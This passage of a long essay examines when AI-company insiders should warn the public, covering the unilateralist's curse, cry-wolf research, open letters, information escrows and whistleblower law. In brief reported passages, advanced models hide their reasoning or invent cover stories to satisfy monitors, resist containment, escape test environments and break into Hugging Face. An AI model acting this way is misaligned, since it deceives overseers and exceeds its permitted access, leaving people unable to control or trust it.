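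Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defences, but it could also help someone make a weapon. An AI insider would face a similar choice over a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen, or a gap in the security around a model's weights. If the insider reveals the gap before the company closes it, thieves can use it immediately. The insider can wait until it is closed and still tell the public that thieves could have taken the weights at any time in the past year.

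Delmas argues that people who leak secrets must take serious precautions, such as editing the documents and choosing carefully who receives them. WikiLeaks put Chelsea Manning's documents online unedited, which she thinks was arguably careless, while Edward Snowden gave his to journalists, who edited them before publishing. An AI insider could similarly show a dangerous test result to a regulator or a specialist reporter, and tell the public only that the company ignored it.

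Testimony about risk rarely helps attackers, who can do nothing with a statement that extinction is 10 percent likely. But it can give people a reason to build the thing it warns about. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this started Britain's own bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

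Someone who hears that AI could overpower everyone may similarly conclude that their own side must have it first. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes a September post by President Trump: "Whoever wins AI, WINS." Trump might well have written that even if no one had warned about AI, but an insider who stresses how powerful AI will become should expect some listeners to want it more.

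### Fear, backlash and delay

A warning can also frighten people without helping them. If a post makes 100 million people miserable for ten minutes each, the total is about 1,900 years of misery, or 24 lifetimes. Someone who thinks small harms to many people add up this way could put *F* at about 20 deaths from distress alone. Despair is more likely after risk testimony, which often gives listeners nothing to do, while a factual disclosure about something happening now, such as a model loose in a bank's computers, is more likely to cause panic.

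Political backlash mostly follows risk testimony, especially when the speaker demands drastic measures. People can accept that one company hid a failed test without taking sides about AI in general, but a call to ban further progress encourages them to take sides. The YouGov figures are a reason to worry about this, because they show concern rising among liberals but not among conservatives. If caution about AI comes to look like one party's cause, the other party may oppose safety rules it would otherwise have accepted.

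A mistaken or badly timed warning can help a less careful competitor. For example, a careful company might have a 60 percent chance of building superintelligence first, and a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. A careless rival might have a 40 percent chance of being first, and a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then 9 percent. If a warning slows only the careful company, so that each is equally likely to be first, the total rises to 10 percent. To bring it back to 9 percent, the warning would also have to get the rival to cut its risk from 15 to 13 percent.

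A factual disclosure usually concerns one company, and it may well be one of the more careful ones. Careful companies run more tests and keep better records of their failures, so their employees have more to leak than employees of a company that never looks for problems. Coxon put pressure on the whole industry, which makes it less likely that a careful company is singled out.

Delay does harm too if AI would have saved lives in the meantime. In the earlier estimate for Anthropic's pause, Coxon's warning had a one-in-a-thousand chance of having caused a delay of two and a half days. If advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year through better medicine, the expected loss from the warning is about 70 lives. Its expected benefit is about 270 lives if the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, but only about 6 at the sceptics' 0.12 percent. So a sceptic who expects AI to save many lives can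 reasonably think the warning did more harm than good. Factual disclosures cause this harm only when they stop or slow a system that was safe.

### Promises and loyalty

Employees of AI companies promise to keep secrets, and their colleagues rely on those promises. Delmas argues that how binding such a promise is depends partly on what the person promised. In her example, a gangster who promises his boss to keep quiet about a killing has no duty to do so. A promise to protect a company's training methods is far more respectable, but it gives little reason to hide a falsified safety test.

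Delmas rejects the view, held by some defenders of secrecy, that a duty of confidentiality forbids people even to weigh the reasons for breaking it, because people who follow the rules of their role without question have sometimes done terrible things. She also argues that loyalty does not settle whether a disclosure is right, since people can do good or great harm whether or not they are loyal. An AI employee who warns the public out of devotion to the company's stated mission may still be mistaken.

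The promise to the company mainly restricts disclosing facts, but testimony about risk can break a more personal confidence. Coxon wrote about executives' private fears. If he had named a colleague who confided in him over dinner, he might have betrayed that person's trust, even without disclosing a company document. Other employees might then stop sharing their doubts with one another, which would make the company more dangerous.

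A disclosure can also lower the public's trust in a company. Delmas thinks this is no loss if the institution never deserved trust, but she notes that distrust can spread from one agency to another. If an insider reveals that one AI company falsified its tests, people may stop believing honest testers elsewhere.

### Twenty insiders with one secret

Suppose that 20 well-meaning insiders know the same secret, and that revealing it would do more harm than good. Each decides independently and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that disclosure would be good. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 percent, so the chance that at least one of them reveals the secret and does the harm is about 88 percent.

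Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If *q* is the chance that someone mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people takes it is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, and they offer three ways to do it:

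1. **Share evidence and reasoning.** This may settle the disagreement, though people sometimes cannot share information safely when the dispute is about whether to release it.
2. **Correct for being the outlier.** Before acting, a person should ask how good the action would look if everyone else had judged against it. In one worked example, two people should each act only if their estimate is more than about half a standard deviation above zero, and four people only if it is a full standard deviation above.
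3. **Defer in action but not in belief.** A person can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. If the 20 insiders voted, the chance that 11 or more would make the mistake is less than one in a million.

The unilateralist's curse is most serious for dangerous technical details, such as a recipe for a weapon, which nobody can take back once they are published. It hardly applies to repeating a fear that nearly 1,400 employees have already signed a statement about. The risk is also lower when later checks can catch a mistake. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising drug that may have side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because years of trials will test its safety. Similarly, critics can answer a mistaken forecast in public.

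### When the bias runs towards silence

In the model, nothing happens if everyone holds back, but while AI insiders keep quiet, their companies continue to expose the public to a risk it has not agreed to take. Armstrong says the curse is serious for future AI because it is a new and under-regulated technology with a small chance of extreme harm, and he wants large technology companies to allow for the curse too. If five companies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one builds it is 41 percent, and an insider's warning may be the only check on the most optimistic company.

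The result of an imaginary vote on whether to speak out also depends on who is included. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among those people would have gone against the leak. But many outsiders might have voted for it, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that there is a case for including everyone the decision affects.

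How much insiders would personally lose by speaking changes the result even more. The table shows the chance that at least one of 20 insiders discloses, assuming that willingness to accept that loss is unrelated to judgement.

| Insiders willing to bear the cost | Harmful disclosure, which each has a 10% chance of judging good | Good disclosure, which each has a 90% chance of judging good |
|---|---|---|
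| All | 88% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 20 | 10% | 60% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 17% |

Heavy penalties prevent most harmful disclosures, but they also suppress information that nearly every insider thinks the public should have. If one insider in 100 is willing to accept the penalty, a good disclosure has an 83 percent chance of never happening. The table may underestimate the chance of both good and bad disclosures, because the people most convinced that they are right are probably also the most willing to sacrifice a career.

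Penalties also weaken the second remedy. It asks insiders to imagine that all their colleagues judged against disclosure, but some colleagues may favour disclosure and stay silent because they fear dismissal. Insiders should correct their own judgement much less when they have good reason to think that fear is keeping others silent. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle would make matters worse in a group whose members are already too reluctant to act alone.

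*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that in most groups, conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters discourage people from acting alone. One of its examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a report of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. His example fits poorly with the case for more warnings, because he did good by refusing to pass one on as real.

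The 88 percent figure also assumes that the insiders judge independently. If all 20 have read the same misleading report and reason in the same way, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken disclosure is only 10 percent. If they form four teams of five, and the members of each team always agree, the chance is 34 percent. But shared mistakes also make voting much less useful. When everyone thinks alike, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time instead of once in a million. AI insiders are probably somewhere between full independence and complete agreement.

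### What tornado warnings reveal about false alarms

Carnation, Washington, has a siren to warn people if the dam above the town fails. It has gone off by mistake several times, and one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. "I just don't trust it anymore," she said. Researchers call this loss of trust the cry-wolf effect. They have studied it closely with tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of U.S. warnings are false alarms.

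*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for differences such as their strength. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

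Casualty figures do not show whether people ignored the warnings, so Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed about 800 residents within a month of severe weather in their county and asked what they had done (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). For each 10-percentage-point rise in a county's share of false alarms, the odds that a person took any protective action fell by about 18 percent. Strangely, a county's actual share did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. It is hard to see how false alarms could have put people off without their noticing, and other differences between the counties may explain part of the result. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution about the finding.

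Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in surveys of more than 4,000 adults in the south-eastern states. The actual share of false alarms made no significant difference to whether people reported taking action. Chance alone probably doesn't explain why the two results differ, but the surveys covered different places and years. Lim and colleagues also asked people how they would react to a false alarm. Relief rose more than any other feeling, and 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, though 38 percent said they would second-guess it.

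LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015) tested the effect of false alarms in a laboratory experiment in which participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, people who received 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations followed the advice less often than those who received 29 in 45, though the effect was moderate. Making false alarms slightly rarer than usual did not significantly improve compliance, but adding the probability of a frost did.

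On balance, these studies suggest that false alarms can make people less responsive, but don't always do so. Silence can also reduce trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked lower trust in the US weather service to both missed tornadoes and false alarms. An insider who keeps quiet to protect their credibility may lose it anyway if an accident follows and the public learns that they knew.

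The tornado percentages do not carry over to AI catastrophe. Researchers can calculate how often tornado warnings are false because residents live through many of them, and each proves right or wrong within the hour. An AI catastrophe could happen only once, so nobody can calculate what share of extinction warnings are false. The response to a warning also differs in scale, since a family need only spend a few minutes in the basement, while a government may have to restrain a huge industry. The tornado research applies better to factual disclosures about smaller AI failures, which recur and can be checked by outsiders. If an employee reports that a model escaped its test environment, but someone had misread a log, people may well doubt the next such report.

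Risk testimony is most like a tornado warning when the speaker gives a date. If insiders say that AI will kill everyone by 2030 and it doesn't happen, many people will call the warning a false alarm in 2031. LeClerc and Joslyn's result suggests that stating a probability would help. An insider who had put the chance at 10 percent could defend the warning much more easily in 2031 than one who had said "we are all going to die".

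### Why survival does not refute the warning

A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Likewise, humanity's survival to 2036 would not make Hubinger's estimate a mistake. If his figure is exactly 10 percent, he thought survival was nine times as likely as the alternative.

Survival is still some evidence against Hubinger. If a listener thinks his estimate of 10 percent and a sceptic's 0.1 percent are equally likely to be right, a safe decade should lower the listener's confidence in Hubinger's estimate from 50 percent to about 47 percent, because Hubinger gave survival a 90 percent chance and the sceptic gave it 99.9 percent. Survival is stronger evidence against a bolder forecast. If three years pass safely without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, the same listener's confidence in Marcus Williams's figure of 70 percent should fall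 from 50 to 23 percent.

Waiting is a slow way to test a 10 percent warning, so it is more useful to examine the steps that are supposed to lead to catastrophe. The case for Hubinger's figure would be much weaker if AI systems did most AI research for several years and progress did not speed up. It would also be weaker if more capable models made fewer attempts to get around their controls, or if researchers found a way to verify a model's aims that held up when outsiders tried hard to break it. An insider who names such tests in advance gives critics a fair chance to prove the warning wrong.

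A warning can also look mistaken because it worked. If governments impose strict controls in response and no catastrophe follows, some people will say there was never any danger. They may be right, or the controls may have prevented a catastrophe. Insiders should say beforehand which measures would lower their estimate of the risk, and by roughly how much, so that they can't claim every safe year as a success.

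### Jensen Huang and the question of motive

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was the most prominent critic of the September warnings. In a CBS interview that Hong reports, he called predictions of catastrophe by 2030 "irresponsible", said they had no basis in science, and put the chance that the world would end that year at zero. Two days after Hong's article, Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions* that Huang had said such predictions "are hurtful".

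Huang has a good point about the date. Nobody has data showing that a catastrophe is more likely by 2030 than by 2040, and people who repeat the year without a probability risk losing trust. He also told CBS that concerns about safety were legitimate, that companies should put engineers to work on it, and that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". But a probability of zero is also a forecast, and it has no better data behind it than Hubinger's 10 percent. It is an extreme forecast because, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can change a probability of exactly zero.

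Jensen Huang also questioned the speakers' motives. Bomey's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported on 10 September that he had dismissed recent AI fears as a way for the cybersecurity sector to win new business. Others had made a similar complaint by June, before Coxon resigned, when The News International published *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). The suspicion is understandable, since saying that a product might end the world also makes it sound extraordinarily powerful.

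This criticism applies much better to a chief executive with something to sell than to a researcher who resigns two months before his shares vest. Even the chief executive's warning may be true, just as a company that sells smoke alarms may be right about the risk of fire. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a speaker, it would also discredit Huang, since a slowdown could cost Nvidia a lot of money.

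Huang said that the AI companies were really "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", not asking for more. Competition law is probably the best example. Rivals who agree to slow down together may be restricting supply, which usually harms customers. Anthropic's call for a "lawful" way to pace releases suggests that it sees this problem. Companies could use a safety agreement as cover for keeping prices high. Governments could reduce that risk by allowing cooperation only on named safety measures and having outsiders check it.

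Other critics suspect the companies of wanting *more* regulation, because expensive rules keep out small competitors. A $5 million audit is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but would take half the revenue of one with $10 million. Martindale notes that the leading Western developers favour outside governance, while supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are much less keen. That pattern fits the suspicion, but it also fits a sincere belief that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

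It is better to judge a proposal by its content than by guesses about motive. Amodei's plan for independent watchdogs would let outsiders examine Anthropic's work. A rule that exempted Anthropic and burdened everyone else would deserve much more suspicion. An insider who calls for regulation should say how it would affect their employer and their shares. Their warning will be more credible if the rules they propose would burden their own company the most.

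## Speaking alone, in a group, anonymously or not at all

An insider with a concern can tell a manager, post it online, resign over it, take it to a reporter or sign a letter with many colleagues. The choice affects who believes the insider, what changes and how much the insider loses. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives the organisation more time to hear their complaints.

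Insiders can use exit (leaving), voice (speaking), both or neither. Coxon resigned and spoke, while Hubinger spoke and stayed. Others may leave quietly or stay and say nothing.

| Option | Credibility with the public | Influence on the company | Cost to the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the concern inside | None, since the public hears nothing | High if managers have missed something, low if they know and disagree | Usually low |
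| Speak publicly while employed | High, because the speaker has current knowledge and a job to lose | Continues, though managers may stop confiding in the speaker | Possible dismissal |
| Resign publicly | High at first, but the speaker's knowledge soon goes out of date | Only through public pressure | Certain loss of salary and unvested shares |
| Leave quietly | None | Slight, unless many people leave | The same certain losses, but other employers have less reason to object |
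| Talk anonymously to a journalist | Depends on the journalist and on any documents | Can force the company to reply | Low unless the company identifies the source |
| Sign a joint statement | Good evidence of how many agree, weaker evidence of what each believes | Large if the company needs the signatories | Low in a big group, higher in a small one |

Employees' objections tend to have more effect when they can credibly threaten to leave. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. He was back within five days, and most of the old board left, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) recounts. So the staff of an AI company can overrule its board if enough of them act together. But these employees were bringing back a chief executive whose plans would make their shares worth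 millions of dollars, and they might not risk those shares to delay a dangerous model.

Exit also has drawbacks, as Hirschman pointed out. The people who care most about quality are often the first to go. If the ten most worried members of a safety team resign, their less worried colleagues will advise on the next release. Leaving also doesn't always get a person away from the harm. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a society that depends on the public schools, and a researcher who quits an AI company will still be in danger if its next system escapes human control.

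### Staying to do safety work

A safety researcher can argue for staying on the grounds that only employees can do much of the work that might prevent a catastrophe. They can examine unreleased models, change how the company trains them, and object to decisions before they are final. A replacement might do this work less well.

A researcher who would do more good by staying silently in the job than by resigning to warn the public may do still more by giving the warning without resigning. Suppose the researcher's work over the next two years would remove two millionths of the danger, a replacement's would remove one millionth, and a public warning would remove half a millionth. Staying is then worth one millionth, twice as much as resigning to give the warning. If the researcher gives the warning without resigning and has a 30 percent chance of dismissal, the expected benefit is 0.7 millionths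 from working and 0.5 from the warning, or 1.2 in all. On these invented figures, silence does more good only if the chance of dismissal is above 50 percent.

The argument for staying can also excuse silence indefinitely, because the more recklessly a company behaves, the more it seems to need careful people. Hirschman saw this in American officials who had private doubts about the Vietnam War and became increasingly convinced that they had to stay to prevent something worse. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could discount them in advance. President Johnson reportedly greeted one doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

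A team's influence can also fade slowly. Platformer describes how Meta, Google and Twitter hired idealistic people to build safeguards, gave their work priority for a while and then gradually cut their funding as executives lost interest. AIWI's collection of anonymous disclosures suggests something similar happened at OpenAI, which disbanded two safety teams in under two years and cut the time for safety tests of its flagship models from months to days.

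A researcher can guard against this by deciding in advance what would show that staying had failed, such as the company releasing a model that the safety team had rejected, or a year passing without the team's findings changing any decision. They could write these conditions down, leaving out anything confidential, and give them to a friend outside the company who has no financial stake in it. If the conditions come true and the researcher leaves quietly, they give up pay and shares without telling the public anything. Outsiders may become suspicious when several people leave one team, but they can't tell whether the cause was the danger, the pay or a quarrel with the boss.

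### Two open letters

The 13 insiders who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 asked AI companies to promise that they would:

1. not use agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits;
2. create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
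3. let staff raise concerns publicly as well, as long as they protect trade secrets; and
4. not retaliate against people who publicly reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once a good anonymous process existed, people should try it before going public. They asked for the freedom to warn but said little about what they would warn of, and Platformer criticised them for this at the time. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made just one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some employees believed that an updated GPT-4 had gone into Microsoft's Bing search engine before anyone had tested it properly, which Microsoft denied. Confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail, as Platformer acknowledges, but the signatories also said little about what safe development would look like, which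 they could have described without revealing any secrets.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and eventually nearly 1,400. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A policy expert who had talked to signatories said many of them "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

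| | *A Right to Warn* (2024) | *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the signatories addressed | AI companies | The US government |
| What they asked for | Protection for people who criticise their employers | Tools for slowing automated AI development if necessary |
| The worst danger they named | Human extinction | AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it |
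| Who signed | 13 people, six of them anonymously | Nearly 1,400 people, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta |
| How employers responded | OpenAI defended its safety record | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter |
| What signing cost | Possible retaliation; all four current OpenAI employees hid their names | Probably very little at companies that endorsed it |

Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the 2026 letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee who publicly agrees with the chief executive gives up nothing, so the signature is weak evidence of how strongly that employee feels. Some people may have signed because it would have looked odd not to. By contrast, the four OpenAI employees who signed anonymously in 2024 were making demands of their own employer.

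Most employees had not signed by the end of the first day. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's count, which put the share of signers at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough, because Trask took the headcounts from LinkedIn. They also don't show that everyone else disagreed, since the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. thezvi noticed that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing. If its leaders disliked the letter, signing would have taken more courage for one of its engineers than for one of Anthropic's.

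### Why a moderate text wins more names

Imagine that 800 of a company's 1,000 employees would sign a letter asking the government to prepare to slow AI down. 200 of them would also sign a demand to slow down now, and 30 would sign one for a ban. If the organisers want as many names as possible, they will choose the mildest text and get all 800. Readers will then know that 800 people want preparations, but not that 200 of them want a slowdown now. If the organisers publish the demand for a ban instead, they will get 30 names, and readers may conclude that the other 970 employees are not worried.

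*Pacing the Frontier* is moderate in this way. thezvi, who supports the letter, credits its success to several choices of wording. The letter is about preparing to act rather than acting now, uses the word "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and does not spell out the danger of extinction. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent could sign it as comfortably as someone who puts it at 50 percent. The signatures are therefore good evidence that insiders want the option of slowing down, but poor evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

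Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, thought the letter was progress but far too soft. He objected to its statement that society may need time "to address emerging risks". He argued that the public would take these risks to mean today's models breaking out of test environments, while many signatories would mean future systems that could wipe out humanity. He would have preferred the letter to say that society may need the option to *stop* before automated AI research gets out of control. thezvi also preferred that version, but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatories.

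The organisers partly solved this problem by letting signatories add personal comments. When the letter had 1,171 signatories, 76 had added one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". An insider whose fears go beyond a joint text can sign it to add to the numbers and describe the other fears in a comment, although the comment will attract less attention and may carry more risk.

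Some listeners care more about how many people sign a statement than about its details. A commenter on thezvi's post, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said politicians know they lack expertise and that a credible public statement helps them justify acting. Another commenter argued that open letters work when employees pressure their own managers, and doubted that the letter under discussion would change US policy. Altman's return to OpenAI fits the second view, because the employees could hurt the company by leaving but have no comparable leverage over the government.

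### More than two dozen unnamed sources

People who talk to journalists anonymously can say things that their employers would never endorse. But readers can't judge a source they can't identify, so documents matter more. In August 2025 the press obtained a 200-page internal Meta document whose rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual exchanges with children. Readers could judge the rules without knowing who had leaked them. According to AIWI, 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation.

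*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story of 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their newest internal models. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. The most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or made up a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

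Having so many sources makes it unlikely that one person with a grudge misled the reporter. But readers cannot tell how many of the sources worked at each company, how many had used the models themselves, or how many were repeating what colleagues had told them. They also cannot tell whether all the sources supported every claim or only two or three supported the most alarming ones. "Many employees" might mean 50 people or 5,000. By Trask's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 16,000 employees in July, so two dozen sources would be about 0.15 percent of the staff, even if all of them worked there. The story also includes no test results that an outside expert could examine.

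The companies' replies offer a little support. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned a delay to pretraining, probably the one Amodei announced six days later. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that employees were afraid. This is far from confirming that the models are uncontrollable, but the story did lead both companies to comment on the record.

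A reporter could make a story based on anonymous sources easier to assess without exposing anyone, for instance by saying that 15 of the sources were current employees, nine had tested the models themselves and six had independently described the same failure. Insiders who agree to speak anonymously can ask the reporter to include such details.

### Who goes first

Each of those people may have found it easier to talk because others already had. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) discuss the difficulty of going first, mainly in cases of sexual harassment, where one victim's complaint often brings others forward. They compare potential complainants to hungry penguins at the edge of the ice. The water holds fish but may also hold a killer whale, so no penguin wants to dive first and all of them may go hungry. The first person to complain faces the greatest risk of retaliation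 and disbelief. That person may also be unsure whether what they saw was wrong, and would feel more confident if someone else had objected to it.

Suppose five employees have seen the same alarming test result, and each will speak publicly only if at least two others do. All five would be happy to speak together, but if nobody has spoken, nobody will. If one of them decided to speak regardless, the other four would each see only one speaker and stay silent. If two did, the remaining three would each see two speakers and join in. The same fears could therefore lead to all five speaking or none, depending on whether anyone is willing to go first and how many are.

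Simply knowing what colleagues think can help. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to accept terms for military AI that Anthropic had refused. Workers at the two companies being pressed responded with an open letter saying the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the organisers verified each signature but let people stay anonymous, so employees could see how many colleagues agreed without learning who they were. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, saying it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed.

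### Holding reports until they match

Ayres and Unkovic propose an information escrow, in which a trusted intermediary holds a sealed report and passes it on only if enough others match it. Each of the five employees could deposit a report with instructions to release it once the intermediary held two more about the same test. The intermediary would then release all three together, so nobody would have to go first. The other two employees would see three speakers, which is enough for them to join.

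This works only if enough people use the escrow. The table shows the chance of a release if each of the five is equally likely to make a deposit and decides independently.

| Chance that each employee deposits a report | Release after two reports | Release after three reports |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 47% | 16% |
| 60% | 91% | 68% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 99% |

Releasing reports once two have been filed would disclose more of them, but each of these employees would then have only one companion when they wanted two. Requiring more reports also reduces the unilateralist's curse. If each of the five independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly favouring a harmful disclosure, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one does, but under a 1 percent chance that at least three do.

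Ayres and Unkovic simulated an escrow for harassment complaints at a university, using informal guesses from professors and students about how people would behave. When only 10 percent of victims would complain alone, the escrow raised the chance that the university would investigate a harasser from 27 to 31 percent. Even then, about three-quarters of the deposited complaints were never matched, and 97 percent were never matched when the escrow required three reports before releasing them. When 70 percent of victims would have complained anyway, the escrow slightly reduced the chance of an investigation, because some people who would have spoken deposited complaints that were never matched. An escrow is therefore most useful where fear keeps most people quiet and several people know about the same problem.

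A nonprofit called Psst has run a service of this kind for technology and US government workers since January 2025. Time reports that users can talk to a lawyer immediately or ask the lawyers to act only if someone else reports a similar concern. The user's computer encrypts the report before sending it, but leaves the company's name and the area of work readable so that Psst can look for matches. If it finds one, its lawyers decrypt the reports and contact each person separately, without telling either who the other is, according to Psst. The two can later act together if both want to. In August 2025, Psst had five employees and a network of outside lawyers (Jones, 2025, *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*).

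Users have to trust Psst's lawyers, who match the reports by hand and hold the key that can open them. Researchers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab have built a prototype that would require less trust. Trapp explains in *Selfhood in the Shadows* that the prototype splits each encrypted report into fragments and stores them on servers run by different organisations. The servers release the fragments only when enough matching reports have arrived, so no single administrator can read a report early. The lab has also found a way for people to prove where they work without naming themselves. The user emails a computer-generated grocery list, which looks ordinary to the employer, from a work account to a personal one. The user then uploads the message, which carries a digital signature from the employer's mail server.

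An escrow is likely to help most when several employees each know part of a story. One might know that managers shortened a safety test, for example, and another that the company described the test to a regulator as complete. Jones notes that technology companies increasingly divide up information so that few employees can see all of it. An escrow is less useful for a secret that only one person has seen, because it will never find a match. A general fear of extinction would find one almost immediately, but the public has already heard it, and Psst wants information that adds significantly to what people know.

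Waiting for a match is dangerous if the problem is urgent. Ayres and Unkovic would let people go ahead alone at any time after making a deposit, and Psst offers a legal consultation without a match. An insider worried about a release planned for March could deposit a report in January and, if nobody else has come forward by February, ask for a lawyer's help then.

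## What the law protects when the danger is unproven

Most private employees in the United States work at will, so their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private companies. An insider who warns the public therefore usually needs a particular statute for protection against dismissal. Most whistleblower statutes are about reporting illegal acts, so a lawyer advising the insider will probably ask early on which law the company has broken.

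*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can clearly create a risk without breaking any law, for instance by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that they are revealing a violation of the law. A bookkeeper who finds two sets of accounts can meet that test. Jacob Coxon could not meet it when he accused two AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives, because he named no violation.

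The law focuses on illegality partly because a judge can compare what a company did with what a statute required, but has no settled way to decide whether a lawful research programme is too dangerous.

Legislators can narrow the gap by making more of the dangerous conduct illegal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. A large company that broke its framework by releasing a model would now be breaking the law. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. An employee with evidence that a company had deliberately misled the public about the danger could report a violation without proving that the danger was real. But a company can commit itself to less by writing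 a vaguer framework.

### Reasonable belief and specific danger

Whistleblower statutes often protect people who turn out to be wrong. Under a *reasonable belief* test, an employee must honestly believe what they report, and a sensible person with the same information must have been able to reach the same conclusion. An engineer who reports that test results were falsified can keep this protection even if a colleague had only mislabelled the files. A *good faith* test is easier to pass because it mainly requires honesty.

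Many AI insiders could pass either test. Surveys have found that many AI researchers have similar fears, so it would be hard to argue that no reasonable person could hold them.

The kind of danger is a bigger obstacle. New York's general whistleblower law, as published by the New York State Senate, protects employees who report something they reasonably believe is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Either condition has been enough only since legislators amended the law in 2021. Before then, judges routinely dismissed claims about violations that created no specific danger to public health, according to a decision published by New York State Courts. The law now protects employees who report such a danger even if the company has broken no law.

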